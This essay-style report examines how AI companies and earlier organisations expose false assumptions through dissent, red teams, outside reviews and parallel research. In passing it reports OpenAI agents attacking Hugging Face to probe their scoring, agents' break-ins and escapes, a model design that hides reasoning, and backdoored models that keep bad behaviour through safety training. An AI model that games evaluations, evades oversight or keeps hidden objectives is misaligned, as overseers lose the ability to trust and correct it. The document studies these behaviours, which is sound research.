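The dispute is partly about which contact with outsiders is legitimate. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job.

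The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* relays a different account from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI looked for a leak after a September article about Astra's design, which reportedly makes its reasoning less visible to people. The company suspected the three researchers of passing details of its designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly in disappearing messages. The three deny breaking any rules.

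Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the original reasons were probably pretexts, because the three say they received different reasons in simultaneous meetings. That is suspicious, but it isn't strong evidence of retaliation. People who often talk to outside safety organisations are more likely to criticise their employer and have more opportunities to share something they shouldn't, so a company that punished only leaks could still fire mostly critics. OpenAI had fired two other researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, including Leopold Aschenbrenner of its superalignment team, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

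The effect on colleagues may be much the same whichever account is true. As long as OpenAI won't say exactly what the three did, other researchers can't tell which conversations are safe, and cautious ones will probably have fewer. OpenAI may have good legal reasons to keep the details private, but it could publish clearer rules about what staff may discuss with outside evaluators.

### What the dissent changed

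The best evidence that dissent has influence concerns politics. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. The company had previously resisted regulation, and employees say they helped change that. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's policy positions mainly to how quickly its technology was advancing.

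Anthropic also made a small concession on legislation. It had privately circulated a draft federal bill under which only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt a dangerous training run, while states would lose many of their powers over AI. After heavy criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about states. Wiblin thinks objections from staff could lead to further changes, but the criticism he describes came largely from the public, so it isn't clear that internal dissent caused this one.

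There is less evidence about training and release. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, cites more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees wanted to keep these models internal, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared executives would put profit first.

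Neither company denied that these debates were happening. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. It also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. This is a fair reply to some of its critics, because unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack.

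Two dozen sources are enough to establish that there was a serious argument, but not how many employees were on each side. Mills doesn't identify a training run or release that the objectors stopped.

| Decision in 2026 | Link to dissent | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman drops a $25 million donation | Researchers had openly criticised the recipient | Political backlash against AI |
| OpenAI supports state bills | Staff say they pushed for this | Faster AI progress; some regulation looked inevitable |
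| Amodei and Altman support slower development, September | Coxon resigned and staff called for a pause the same week | Both had moved in that direction before he resigned |
| OpenAI pauses training | Staff had called for pauses | Break-ins and escapes by its agents |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Some staff feared releasing new models | Poor results in safety tests |

Even the top two rows don't prove that dissent changed a decision, because the companies might have made the same decisions anyway. But in both cases, staff wanted something specific and the company then did it, and employees say their pressure helped with the bills. In the bottom two rows, an accident or a test result would be enough to explain the decision.

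Political decisions may be easier to change than technical ones. A company saves money by cancelling a donation but can lose its lead by cancelling a training run. Changes to political decisions are also easier for outsiders to see. If a researcher privately persuades colleagues that a training run is too dangerous, and they redesign it, journalists are unlikely to hear about it. Ordinary technical arguments must change many decisions this way, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that dissent has no effect on training.

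Most of this dissent also didn't challenge the companies' technical approach. Coxon resigned because he thought language models were improving faster than companies could control them, not because he thought they were a dead end. In their petition, "Pacing the Frontier", the employees asked for a slower pace, which a company can adopt without reconsidering its technical approach. Meeting all the dissenters' demands would challenge the safety assumptions much more than the assumption that large trained models lead to AGI.

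### Leverage without a mandate

Frontier developers listen to their researchers partly because they can't easily replace them. Curi reports that competition for the best researchers pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and an OpenAI investor said chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. Someone close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, though a White House official praised the company as a partner.

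Critics can fairly object that nobody chose these researchers to represent the public. They are a small and unusual group, and their influence depends on how badly a company needs them, which has little to do with whether they're right. A company may listen to a brilliant pretraining specialist but not to a more knowledgeable safety researcher.

Staff have also used this kind of power to protect a company's existing course. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. This was probably the industry's most successful act of dissent, and it overruled the body responsible for putting OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits. Many of the employees had a financial interest in the outcome because a sale of their shares was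 planned.

The objection applies to executives too, since the public didn't elect them either. It is a good argument for letting legislatures decide questions such as how much risk the public should bear, but a much weaker one for ignoring what researchers know. If a researcher reports that a monitor misses a certain kind of deception, colleagues can test the claim regardless of whom the researcher represents.

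A company that gives in to a threat hasn't necessarily learned anything, though. When OpenAI supports a bill because it is afraid of losing staff, its change of position is almost no evidence of whether the bill is good. Researchers also may not keep this leverage for long, because it depends on their being scarce, and their employers are trying to build systems that can do their jobs.

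## Do red teams and outside reviewers find wrong assumptions?

Researchers who criticise their employer risk losing their jobs, so some keep quiet. A company can make criticism part of somebody's job by appointing a red team or asking outsiders to review its work. How useful this is depends a lot on what the company asks them to examine.

AI companies mostly use red teams to test products. Suppose a developer hires 20 people to try to make a new model give instructions for producing a poison. They find 40 ways, and the developer blocks them all. The model is now safer, but nobody has learned whether the developer's plan for its next ten models is sound. A strategy red team would examine the beliefs behind that plan, such as the belief that staff will still be able to monitor models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

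It is also harder to tell whether a strategy red team has done its job well. Product testers can see whether they got the instructions, but it may take years to find out whether an argument against a strategy was right. American intelligence agencies and armed forces have used such reviews for decades, so it may now be possible to judge some of the older ones.

### Team B

In the early 1970s the Soviet Union was rapidly expanding its nuclear forces. The CIA and other agencies regularly gave the president a joint assessment of those forces, called a National Intelligence Estimate. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, thought the estimates understated the Soviet threat. In August 1975 its chairman proposed that a second group examine the same secret data. William Colby, then head of the CIA, resisted the proposal, but his successor, George H.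 W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

The outsiders became known as Team B, although there were three teams. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) reports that the two teams dealing with technical questions had a productive exchange with the government's analysts. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet objectives, and there was little give and take. The committee thought the choice of its members had predetermined the result, because they all came from one part of the spectrum of opinion. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous and articulate opponents.

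The third team's instructions also favored one conclusion, that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates implied, and the team argued for it. According to the introduction to the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976), the team was to determine "whether a good case could be made" for that view.

Some of Team B's claims were badly wrong. POGO, a watchdog group critical of the exercise, notes that the team expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, more than twice the 235 it actually deployed. The team also claimed that the Soviets were working on a "stealthy" submarine, though it had found no evidence of one. POGO agrees that the CIA's estimate was flawed, but thinks the agency had exaggerated the threat. A 1989 CIA review came to a similar view of the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986.

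Two senators on the committee defended Team B. Daniel Patrick Moynihan said it was reasonable to choose people who disagreed with the estimates, since the aim was to learn why earlier ones had been misleading. A similar exercise in 1962 might have used sceptics of the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. Malcolm Wallop noted that the estimates had first said the Soviets wouldn't try to match the number of American missiles, and then that they were unlikely to exceed it by much. He also complained that the committee had judged the quality of the two sides' work without asking which side was right. A third senator, Gary Hart, thought the exercise was camouflage for a political effort to get a bleaker estimate.

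Moynihan and the committee were each right about something. Let $C$ mean that a panel criticises an estimate and $W$ that the estimate is wrong. Then

$$\frac{P(W\mid C)}{P(\neg W\mid C)}=\frac{P(C\mid W)}{P(C\mid \neg W)}\times\frac{P(W)}{P(\neg W)}.$$

If a panel would criticise 80% of wrong estimates and 20% of sound ones, its criticism turns even odds that an estimate is wrong into odds of 4 to 1. If its members would have criticised the estimate whether or not it was sound, their verdict shouldn't change anyone's mind. Moynihan's point is that their arguments may still be good, and readers who can check them may learn something. But somebody leaked the team's conclusions to the press while the data behind them stayed secret, so the public learned the verdict but couldn't properly check the arguments.

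Team B also mostly accepted the CIA's framing of the problem, even though it disputed the agency's conclusions. The committee found that both documents concentrated on military hardware, defined strategic power narrowly, and neglected world events outside the arms race. The Soviet Union's breakup in 1991 had much more to do with its economy and internal politics than with the number of its bombers.

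### Millennium Challenge

In the summer of 2002 the American armed forces held a \$250 million war game called Millennium Challenge. They wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", a new concept for winning wars quickly with better information and precise attacks. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side, known as Red. His forces used unconventional tactics, such as attacking from commercial ships, and defeated the simulated American naval force in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a group that obtains and publishes government records.

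The game's controllers then brought most of the fleet back. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience had worked out which ships would have sunk, but the controllers ruled that only four had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) that the controllers had based the number on how many ships the American side, Blue, needed to continue.

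General Peter Pace, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, defended the decision. Thousands of people were taking part, and stopping the game almost as soon as it began would have been wasteful. That is a good reason to start again, but it doesn't justify what followed. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent orders for Red's forces to his chief of staff. Under one night-time rule, Red's ground forces couldn't start a fight but Blue's could. Blue also fired 117 interceptors at Red's missiles, although the first 50 capable of intercepting them weren't due until 2008, a year after the war in the game was set.

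Van Riper was defending his own performance, and his ratings of how much each restriction mattered were subjective. But he rated several restrictions as minor, including the news coverage, which he considered heavily biased towards Blue. He also recorded the controllers' reasons, such as a shortage of staff at night and computers in use for real operations. These details make his report more credible than a general complaint about cheating.

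The plan for analysing the results defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept. The planners had left out rejection, so Red could win a battle but couldn't show that the concept was a mistake.

Red's victory didn't prove that the assumption was wrong, because it was only one battle in one simulation. The simulation also had a fault that prevented some of Blue's defences from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The fault doesn't explain the defeat, though, because Blue lost only one ship fewer when the naval expert removed all hits by those missiles. The result was a good reason to run the same battle several more times with Red free to do as it liked, since it would have been much better to discover any weakness in a simulation than in a war.

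### The estimate on Iraq's weapons

A few weeks after the war game, American intelligence agencies wrote in an estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, notes that such an estimate is supposed to be the agencies' most authoritative assessment of a subject. After the invasion in 2003, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

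The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in July 2004 that US intelligence agencies had shared a presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and called this "group think". Officials told human intelligence collectors to find out where the weapons were and how many Iraq was making, but never whether there were any. Analysts assumed that sources who denied the programmes were lying or ignorant. The agencies had red teams and devil's advocacy for questioning such presumptions, but nobody used them.

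US intelligence agencies produced their 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs in 19 days, rather than the typical three to six months, because senators wanted it before voting on the war. The agencies skipped the usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that produced the estimate later said outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus", since nobody held a different view.

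That was wrong about at least one important piece of evidence. Iraq had been trying to buy aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. Energy Department specialists, who knew more about enrichment, thought the tubes were probably for something else. The CIA didn't invite them to one of its examinations of the evidence, and a CIA analyst explained to investigators, "We were trying to prove some things," according to Government Executive's *Managing Information* (2004). The agency did ask outside contractors to look at the tubes, but they had one day, used only information from the CIA and didn't question any agency about its analysis. The committee therefore saw their work as rationalisation rather than a challenge.

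Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency did much better. They returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found the evidence there completely consistent with Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for artillery rockets. The CIA replied that Iraq was fooling the inspectors. An independent reviewer with good access had found an important error before the war, but the people who made the error were free to dismiss the finding.

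A competent red team could also have attacked the way analysts explained missing evidence. They had no clear proof of active programmes and put this down to Iraq's skill at hiding them. Suppose someone thinks there's a 50% chance of a secret programme, and that a search would find clear evidence of a real one 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance should fall to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.4}{0.5\times 0.4+0.5\times 1}\approx 29\%.$$

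If Iraq could hide a programme perfectly, the chance would stay at 50%. It can't rise in either case. Good concealment makes missing evidence less informative, but it never turns missing evidence into support. Team B's claim about the submarine has the same weakness.

The committee judged the error with hindsight, which makes it look more obvious than it was. Iraq had hidden a weapons programme before 1991 and surprised the agencies with its progress, so suspicion was reasonable. A good red team in September 2002 would probably have made the analysts less certain without persuading them that Iraq had nothing. That would still have been a large improvement, because they had presented a suspicion as a fact.

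Less confident estimates aren't always more accurate, though. In 2011 American officials asked a red team to review the evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. He was, but the team's members were generally less confident of it than the CIA's lead analysts, and the lowest estimate was about 40%.

### Can a technique replace a red team?

After the Iraq report came out, the CIA's acting head said the agency had added devil's-advocate reviews to all future estimates (Toledo Blade, 2004). Congress also required intelligence agencies to use structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures for avoiding bias. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that hardly anyone had tested whether these techniques work.

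One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The main steps are:

1. List all the possible explanations.
2. Draw a grid with the explanations along the top and the evidence down the side.
3. Rate how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the explanations apart.
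5. Add up only the negative ratings, and prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it.

The last step can give odd results. Mandel and colleagues imagine two explanations rated against five pieces of evidence, one scoring 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 and the other 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The first fits four of the five pieces very well, but the technique ranks the second higher.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half, chosen at random, learned the technique and used it, while the others worked however they liked. All of them had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he spoke. Combined correctly, this information gave a 46%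 chance that he was a Conda and a 31% chance that he was a Dengo, the next most likely tribe.

| | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 relevant facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The technique made analysts more thorough, but it has no step for considering how common each tribe is, and most analysts who used it ignored that information. Both groups did only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing. The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit or a harm, since a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 24 points worse with the technique to 29 points better.

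Mandel and colleagues also looked at the same analysts' probability estimates. Analysts using the technique were better at judging which facts were useful, but slightly less accurate overall. A statistical correction worked much better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they were consistent and added up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. This cut the average error by 61%.

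Neither method helps when the representation is wrong. The experimenters told everyone that there were four tribes. If the man had come from a fifth, careful scoring or averaging would only have produced a better choice among four wrong answers. The technique's first step is to list every explanation, but critics say it gives analysts little guidance on finding ones they haven't thought of.

### What a useful review needs

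Reviewers have to be free to reach either conclusion. Pipes's team and Van Riper weren't, for opposite reasons. Who pays reviewers can also affect this freedom. In 2013 Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the pay mattered by itself. Biased reviews of strategy should also be harder to detect, because the quality of a strategy is harder to measure than pollution.

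Reviewers' access also matters. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. A test with four teams isn't strong evidence, but the result fits with what happened to the CIA's contractors.

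Someone with authority also has to answer the review, but a reply alone isn't enough. NASA answered the 1973 audit of the Space Shuttle and carried on regardless. A better rule would require the organisation to say in writing which findings it rejects, why, and what evidence would change its mind. It could still refuse to change course, but critics could later hold it to the evidence it had named.

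Publishing a review makes it harder to ignore or misrepresent. Van Riper complained to the press in 2002, but the Pentagon didn't release his report until 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it, and then only in part. An AI developer may have good reason to keep some findings secret, such as a weakness it hasn't fixed. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure, which would let some reviewers examine sensitive evidence that the developer can't publish.

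A review can meet all these conditions and still miss a false assumption, because reviewers usually begin with the organisation's own description of the problem. Suppose there's a 30% chance that a set of reviewers all share the organisation's blind spot, and that otherwise each has an independent 50% chance of missing the mistake. With $n$ reviewers, the chance that all of them miss it is

$$0.3+0.7\times 0.5^{\,n}.$$

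That is 65% with one reviewer and 39% with three, but it never falls below 30%, however many the organisation hires. The organisation would do better to find a reviewer who thinks differently. It could also ask reviewers to describe the problem themselves before reading the official version. Someone reviewing a plan for covering the mutilated checkerboard would probably check whether the search was systematic, while someone shown only the board might ask whether it could be covered at all.

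### Reviews of AI developers

Frontier developers already use several kinds of review or have promised to, and they differ in what reviewers may question.

| Review | Who pays the reviewers | What they may question |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stress-testing team | Anthropic | Its alignment methods, but not whether to build frontier models |
| Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Donors, in METR's case | The argument that a model's risk is low |
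| METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack | METR's donors | What the agents did and why |
| OpenAI's proposed safety cases | OpenAI pays the writers; unclear for reviewers | Whether evidence supports a claim of safety |
| Embedded evaluators | Unclear | Execution, and the plan if their terms allow it |

Anthropic announced its Alignment Stress-Testing team, led by Evan Hubinger, in January 2024. The team looks for ways the company's alignment methods could fail, so it comes closer to a strategy red team than most groups in the industry. Its first study tested the assumption that standard safety training would remove bad behaviour a model had already learned. The team trained models to behave badly when they saw a certain cue, and found that the models still did so after safety training. This was a fair test of an assumption many people relied on, though it doesn't show that models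 pick up such behaviour by themselves.

The team has more freedom to criticise than power to decide. Someone as worried about extinction as Hubinger could conclude that the methods need more work, or that nobody should be building these systems yet. His team's job is to help improve the methods, while Anthropic's leaders decide whether to build the systems.

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work, and asked this team and METR to review it. Both broadly agreed that the risk was very low, although METR disagreed with parts of the argument. Unlike the Pentagon with Van Riper, Anthropic published the reviews. METR says it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they have given it free access to models and computing credits. It also needs their cooperation for future work, so it has a reason to stay on good terms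 with them.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy requires an outside review of its Risk Reports only in certain circumstances, and the company chooses the reviewers. The reviewers can say that a model is more dangerous than Anthropic claims. But the policy can allow a risky release if rivals wouldn't hold back either, so finding a high risk doesn't by itself show that Anthropic broke its plan. To challenge the plan, a reviewer would have to question whether Anthropic is right about its rivals, and an expert in testing models may have no special knowledge of that.

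METR's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best example so far of an outsider changing how a problem is described. Early reports said OpenAI's agents were simply trying to get a higher score, in which case OpenAI could concentrate on protecting the answers. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the scoring. If so, better protection might not be enough, and OpenAI would also have to ask why its training had produced agents that would go so far to do this. But METR was examining one incident after it had happened, not whether OpenAI should be training such agents at all.

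OpenAI has also proposed safety cases, which are common in the nuclear and aviation industries. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its advantage over a list of test results is that the writer has to explain how the evidence supports the conclusion, so a reviewer can look for the weakest step.

Safety cases can also make a false assumption look official. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, and a second company had served as independent adviser. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as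 paperwork. An AI developer could make a similar mistake with a family of models that had caused no serious harm so far. An outside reviewer would be more likely to catch it if the developer had to list the assumptions that would undermine its safety argument if false, and if the reviewer could add to the list.

Embedded evaluators could do more than any of these, because they would see the company's work as it happened. It is hard to tell how far Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their September 2026 promises to admit them. In December Jared Kaplan still listed auditors inside companies among the measures he favoured, which suggests they weren't yet routine across the industry.

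In OpenAI's trial review with METR and Redwood Research, neither organisation had checked OpenAI's claim to have fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI could check the fixes the following week.

The same closeness could make evaluators less independent, because people who spend every day with a company's researchers may come to see problems as the researchers do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at American reactors and normally moves them after at most seven years so that they don't get too close to the staff. AI evaluators may need to move sooner, and they may already share much of the staff's outlook when they arrive. METR's founder used to work at OpenAI, and Redwood has written research with Anthropic's stress-testing team. That experience helps them find faults in a monitoring system, but it makes them less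 likely to ask whether Richard Sutton is right about language models or whether powerful AI really is coming anyway. A company that wanted those questions asked would need to invite a few evaluators who don't already share its answers.

Evaluators would also need staff willing to talk to them. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR, may have made researchers less likely to share doubts about a training run with an evaluator working alongside them.

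## When should an organisation back several approaches at once?

An organisation can protect itself against a false assumption, even if nobody ever finds the mistake, by also funding an approach that doesn't need the assumption. That approach may work when the main one fails. But it takes money and people from the main approach, so the organisation needs a way to decide when a second approach is worth funding.

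### Nelson's argument for parallel research

In the 1950s, economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, criticised the Air Force for specifying entire weapons before development began. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, made a mathematical case for starting several designs instead, and he developed it in an article in 1961. The argument has three parts:

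1. Early estimates of what a design will cost and how well it will work are poor.
2. The early stages of development are cheap compared with the later ones.
3. Work in the early stages greatly improves the estimates, so the developer can drop the weaker designs before spending most of the money.

Suppose several aircraft designs look equally good on paper. Each would cost about $1 billion, but the true costs vary independently around that average, with a standard deviation of $100 million. A prototype costs $20 million and reveals the true cost of its design. If the costs follow a normal distribution, the developer can expect these results from building the cheapest design:

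| Prototypes | Expected cost of the cheapest design | Saving from the last prototype |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 million | – |
| 2 | $944 million | $56 million |
| 3 | $915 million | $28 million |
| 4 | $897 million | $18 million |

At $20 million per prototype, the developer should build three, because a fourth isn't worth the money. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that RAND's economists also found little to gain beyond three or four. If each prototype cost only $10 million, the developer should build six.

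The right number of approaches can be much larger when one success would pay for many failures. If each idea has an independent 5% chance of producing something worth $40 billion, and a second success adds nothing, the fourth idea still adds $1.7 billion in expected value. If each idea costs $1 billion to try, the first 14 are worth funding. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that with similarly lopsided payoffs, the best number of trials falls as the cost of each trial rises.

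A developer could instead try the approaches one after another. If there are three approaches and each has a 50% chance, at least one will succeed 87.5% of the time, whether they are tried in parallel or in sequence. But a developer who tries them in sequence and stops at the first success will pay for only 1.75 approaches on average instead of three. Three attempts in a row may take three times as long, however, so Nelson thought parallel work was most suitable when time was short and nobody knew enough to choose with confidence. With more time, he would have done more background research before developing anything.

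### The Manhattan Project's routes to fissile material

Nelson's example was the atomic bomb. In 1942 the project's leaders were considering four ways to make fuel for it. Three separated uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. Gaseous diffusion pushed uranium gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes, which the lighter atoms got through more easily. The electromagnetic method sent charged uranium atoms past a magnet, which bent the paths of the lighter ones more. The centrifuge spun the gas so that the heavier atoms moved outwards. The fourth method made plutonium in a reactor.

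The experts' favourite kept changing, as the Department of Energy (2010) recounts in its history of the project:

- In 1940 many scientists thought the centrifuge was the best hope.
- In July 1941 a British report recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the other methods, including plutonium.
- In the autumn of 1942 the electromagnetic method was ahead, and a committee considered putting all its money on it until James Conant, one of the project's leaders, argued against this.
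- Within weeks, a review committee put gaseous diffusion first and expressed doubts about the electromagnetic method.
- By the summer of 1944 even the British had given up on gaseous diffusion.

In a letter that Lenfle quotes, Conant warned in the spring of 1942 that anyone who discarded some of the methods might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The experts' changes of opinion suggest he was right, since the method chosen on their advice would have depended on when they gave it.

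Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the spending on each plant up to the end of 1945:

| Route | Cost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | $512 million | Partly enriched uranium in 1945 |
| Electromagnetic separation | $478 million | Final enrichment of uranium for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Thermal diffusion | $16 million | Slightly enriched uranium for the other plants |
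| Plutonium production at Hanford | $390 million | Fuel for the first test and the Nagasaki bomb |
| Centrifuge | No separate figure | None; cancelled in November 1942 |

Thermal diffusion, which separates uranium isotopes in tall columns that are hot on one side and cold on the other, wasn't among the four. The project's leaders had passed over it, but Philip Abelson continued to work on it for the Navy, which President Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb project. In 1944, with the other uranium plants in trouble, Robert Oppenheimer suggested using Abelson's method for the first stage of enrichment. Abelson's plant had 100 columns, and the Army gave a contractor 90 days to get one with 2,142 running. The new plant accounted for less than 1% of the project's total spending, and the method was available only because the Navy had paid for the research outside the project.

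The uranium plants eventually worked in sequence, with thermal diffusion feeding gaseous diffusion and gaseous diffusion feeding the electromagnetic plant. Lenfle concludes that theories of parallel research focus too much on choosing a winner, when a developer can also combine approaches or add new ones. He describes the methods as pure competitors until mid-1944, but the Department of Energy history dates the change to late summer 1943, when the project's leaders cut back the gaseous diffusion plant and planned to feed its output to the electromagnetic one. The earlier date makes the combination look less like a sudden discovery, but it supports Lenfle's main point.

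The project fits only part of Nelson's argument. Its leaders cancelled the centrifuge before spending much on it, after vibration kept causing parts of a test model to fail. But they skipped the pilot plants for the other methods and went straight to full-scale construction, so they did much of the large spending before they had the information pilot plants would have provided. General Groves accepted this because he thought time mattered more than money. A company with no comparable emergency would find it hard to justify building two $500 million plants to do much the same job.

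The leaders' judgement of the centrifuge was also right only for their wartime purpose. The centrifuge couldn't have helped to win the war, but engineers later solved its problems, and it eventually replaced gaseous diffusion as the main way of enriching uranium.

### Ten approaches and one assumption

Uranium and plutonium were a good pair to back because they had different problems, so a setback with one wouldn't necessarily affect the other. Scientists knew a fair amount about uranium-235 but found it extremely hard to separate. Plutonium was easier to separate because it could be done chemically, but scientists knew almost nothing about it. Both fuels depended on the assumption that a fast chain reaction would produce a large explosion, and if that had been false, building more plants wouldn't have helped.

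An organisation can easily have many approaches that share an assumption. Suppose it funds ten, and they all depend on the same assumption, in which it has 60% confidence. If the assumption is true, each approach has an independent 30% chance of success. If it's false, they all fail. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$0.6\,(1-0.7^{10})\approx 58\%.$$

Each approach has an 18% chance of success, since 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If the ten approaches were independent, the chance of at least one success would be $1-0.82^{10}$, or 86%. But they share an assumption that has only a 60% chance of being true, so the chance of at least one success cannot exceed 60%, however many similar approaches the organisation funds.

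Now suppose it replaces some of them with approaches that work only if the assumption is false, each with a 10% chance in that case:

| Approaches funded | Chance of success if the assumption is true | Chance if it is false | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten that need the assumption | 97% | 0% | 58% |
| Nine that need it, one alternative | 96% | 10% | 62% |
| Seven that need it, three alternatives | 92% | 27% | 66% |

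A single alternative has only a 4% chance of success, because the assumption has to be false and the approach then has to work. A committee that ranked proposals one at a time would always choose another approach of the usual kind, which has an 18% chance. But the tenth usual approach adds less than one percentage point to the chance that at least one approach succeeds, while an alternative adds four. That chance peaks at about 67% when four of the ten approaches are alternatives, and falls with more.

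The result depends heavily on the 60% figure. With 95% confidence in the assumption, replacing one approach would lower the chance of success from 92.3% to 91.7%. The break-even point is about 89% confidence. By this calculation, a company that is sincerely 95% sure that language models lead to AGI is not irrational to fund nothing else. But it should question whether its 95% is justified, given how far chess experts overestimated their colleagues' ability to see past a familiar idea.

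The example is simplified. In it, all the approaches cost the same, work on one reveals nothing useful about another, every success is equally valuable, and a tenth of the budget is enough to give any approach a fair chance. The organisation also chooses once instead of adjusting as it learns. Most importantly, it already knows which assumption its approaches share. In practice, ten teams may describe their work as completely different because none of them has noticed the assumption they share.

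### Zollman's model of scientific communities

Even when a real alternative exists, researchers may abandon it too early. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used computer simulations to ask whether scientists would make this mistake less often if they knew less about one another's results. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain his model with an example about doctors:

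1. An old drug works 50% of the time. A new drug works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, and the doctors don't know which. In fact it is slightly better.
2. Each doctor begins with a random degree of confidence in the new drug, and prescribes whichever drug seems better.
3. In every round, each doctor treats 1,000 patients, then updates by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
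4. If every doctor comes to prefer the old drug, nobody tests the new one again, and the mistake is permanent.

Because the drugs differ so little, the new one often does poorly by chance. In a trial of 1,000 patients, it will work fewer than 500 times about 46% of the time, and 480 times or fewer about one time in ten. If a doctor who is 53% confident in the new drug sees it work for only 480 patients, their confidence falls to 49% and they go back to the old drug. If everyone sees that result, other doctors with mild confidence in the new drug will go back too. If the doctors are instead arranged in a ring, where each hears from only two others, those farther away will keep testing the new drug and may later persuade the rest.

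Zollman found that the ring was more likely than the fully connected group to settle on the better drug, but took longer. He later applied this kind of model to research on stomach ulcers (Zollman 2009). An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and research on the idea nearly stopped. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. Doctors might have reached the answer sooner if fewer of them had believed the 1954 study, though such histories are easier to tell when the minority turns out to be right.

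Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with other numbers and found that the ring's advantage mostly disappeared. It shrank to about two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and was gone at 53%. It was also smaller when there were more doctors or each treated more patients per round. They conclude that less communication helps only when learning is very difficult, that communities rarely know whether they are in that situation, and that there are always better ways to improve a search.

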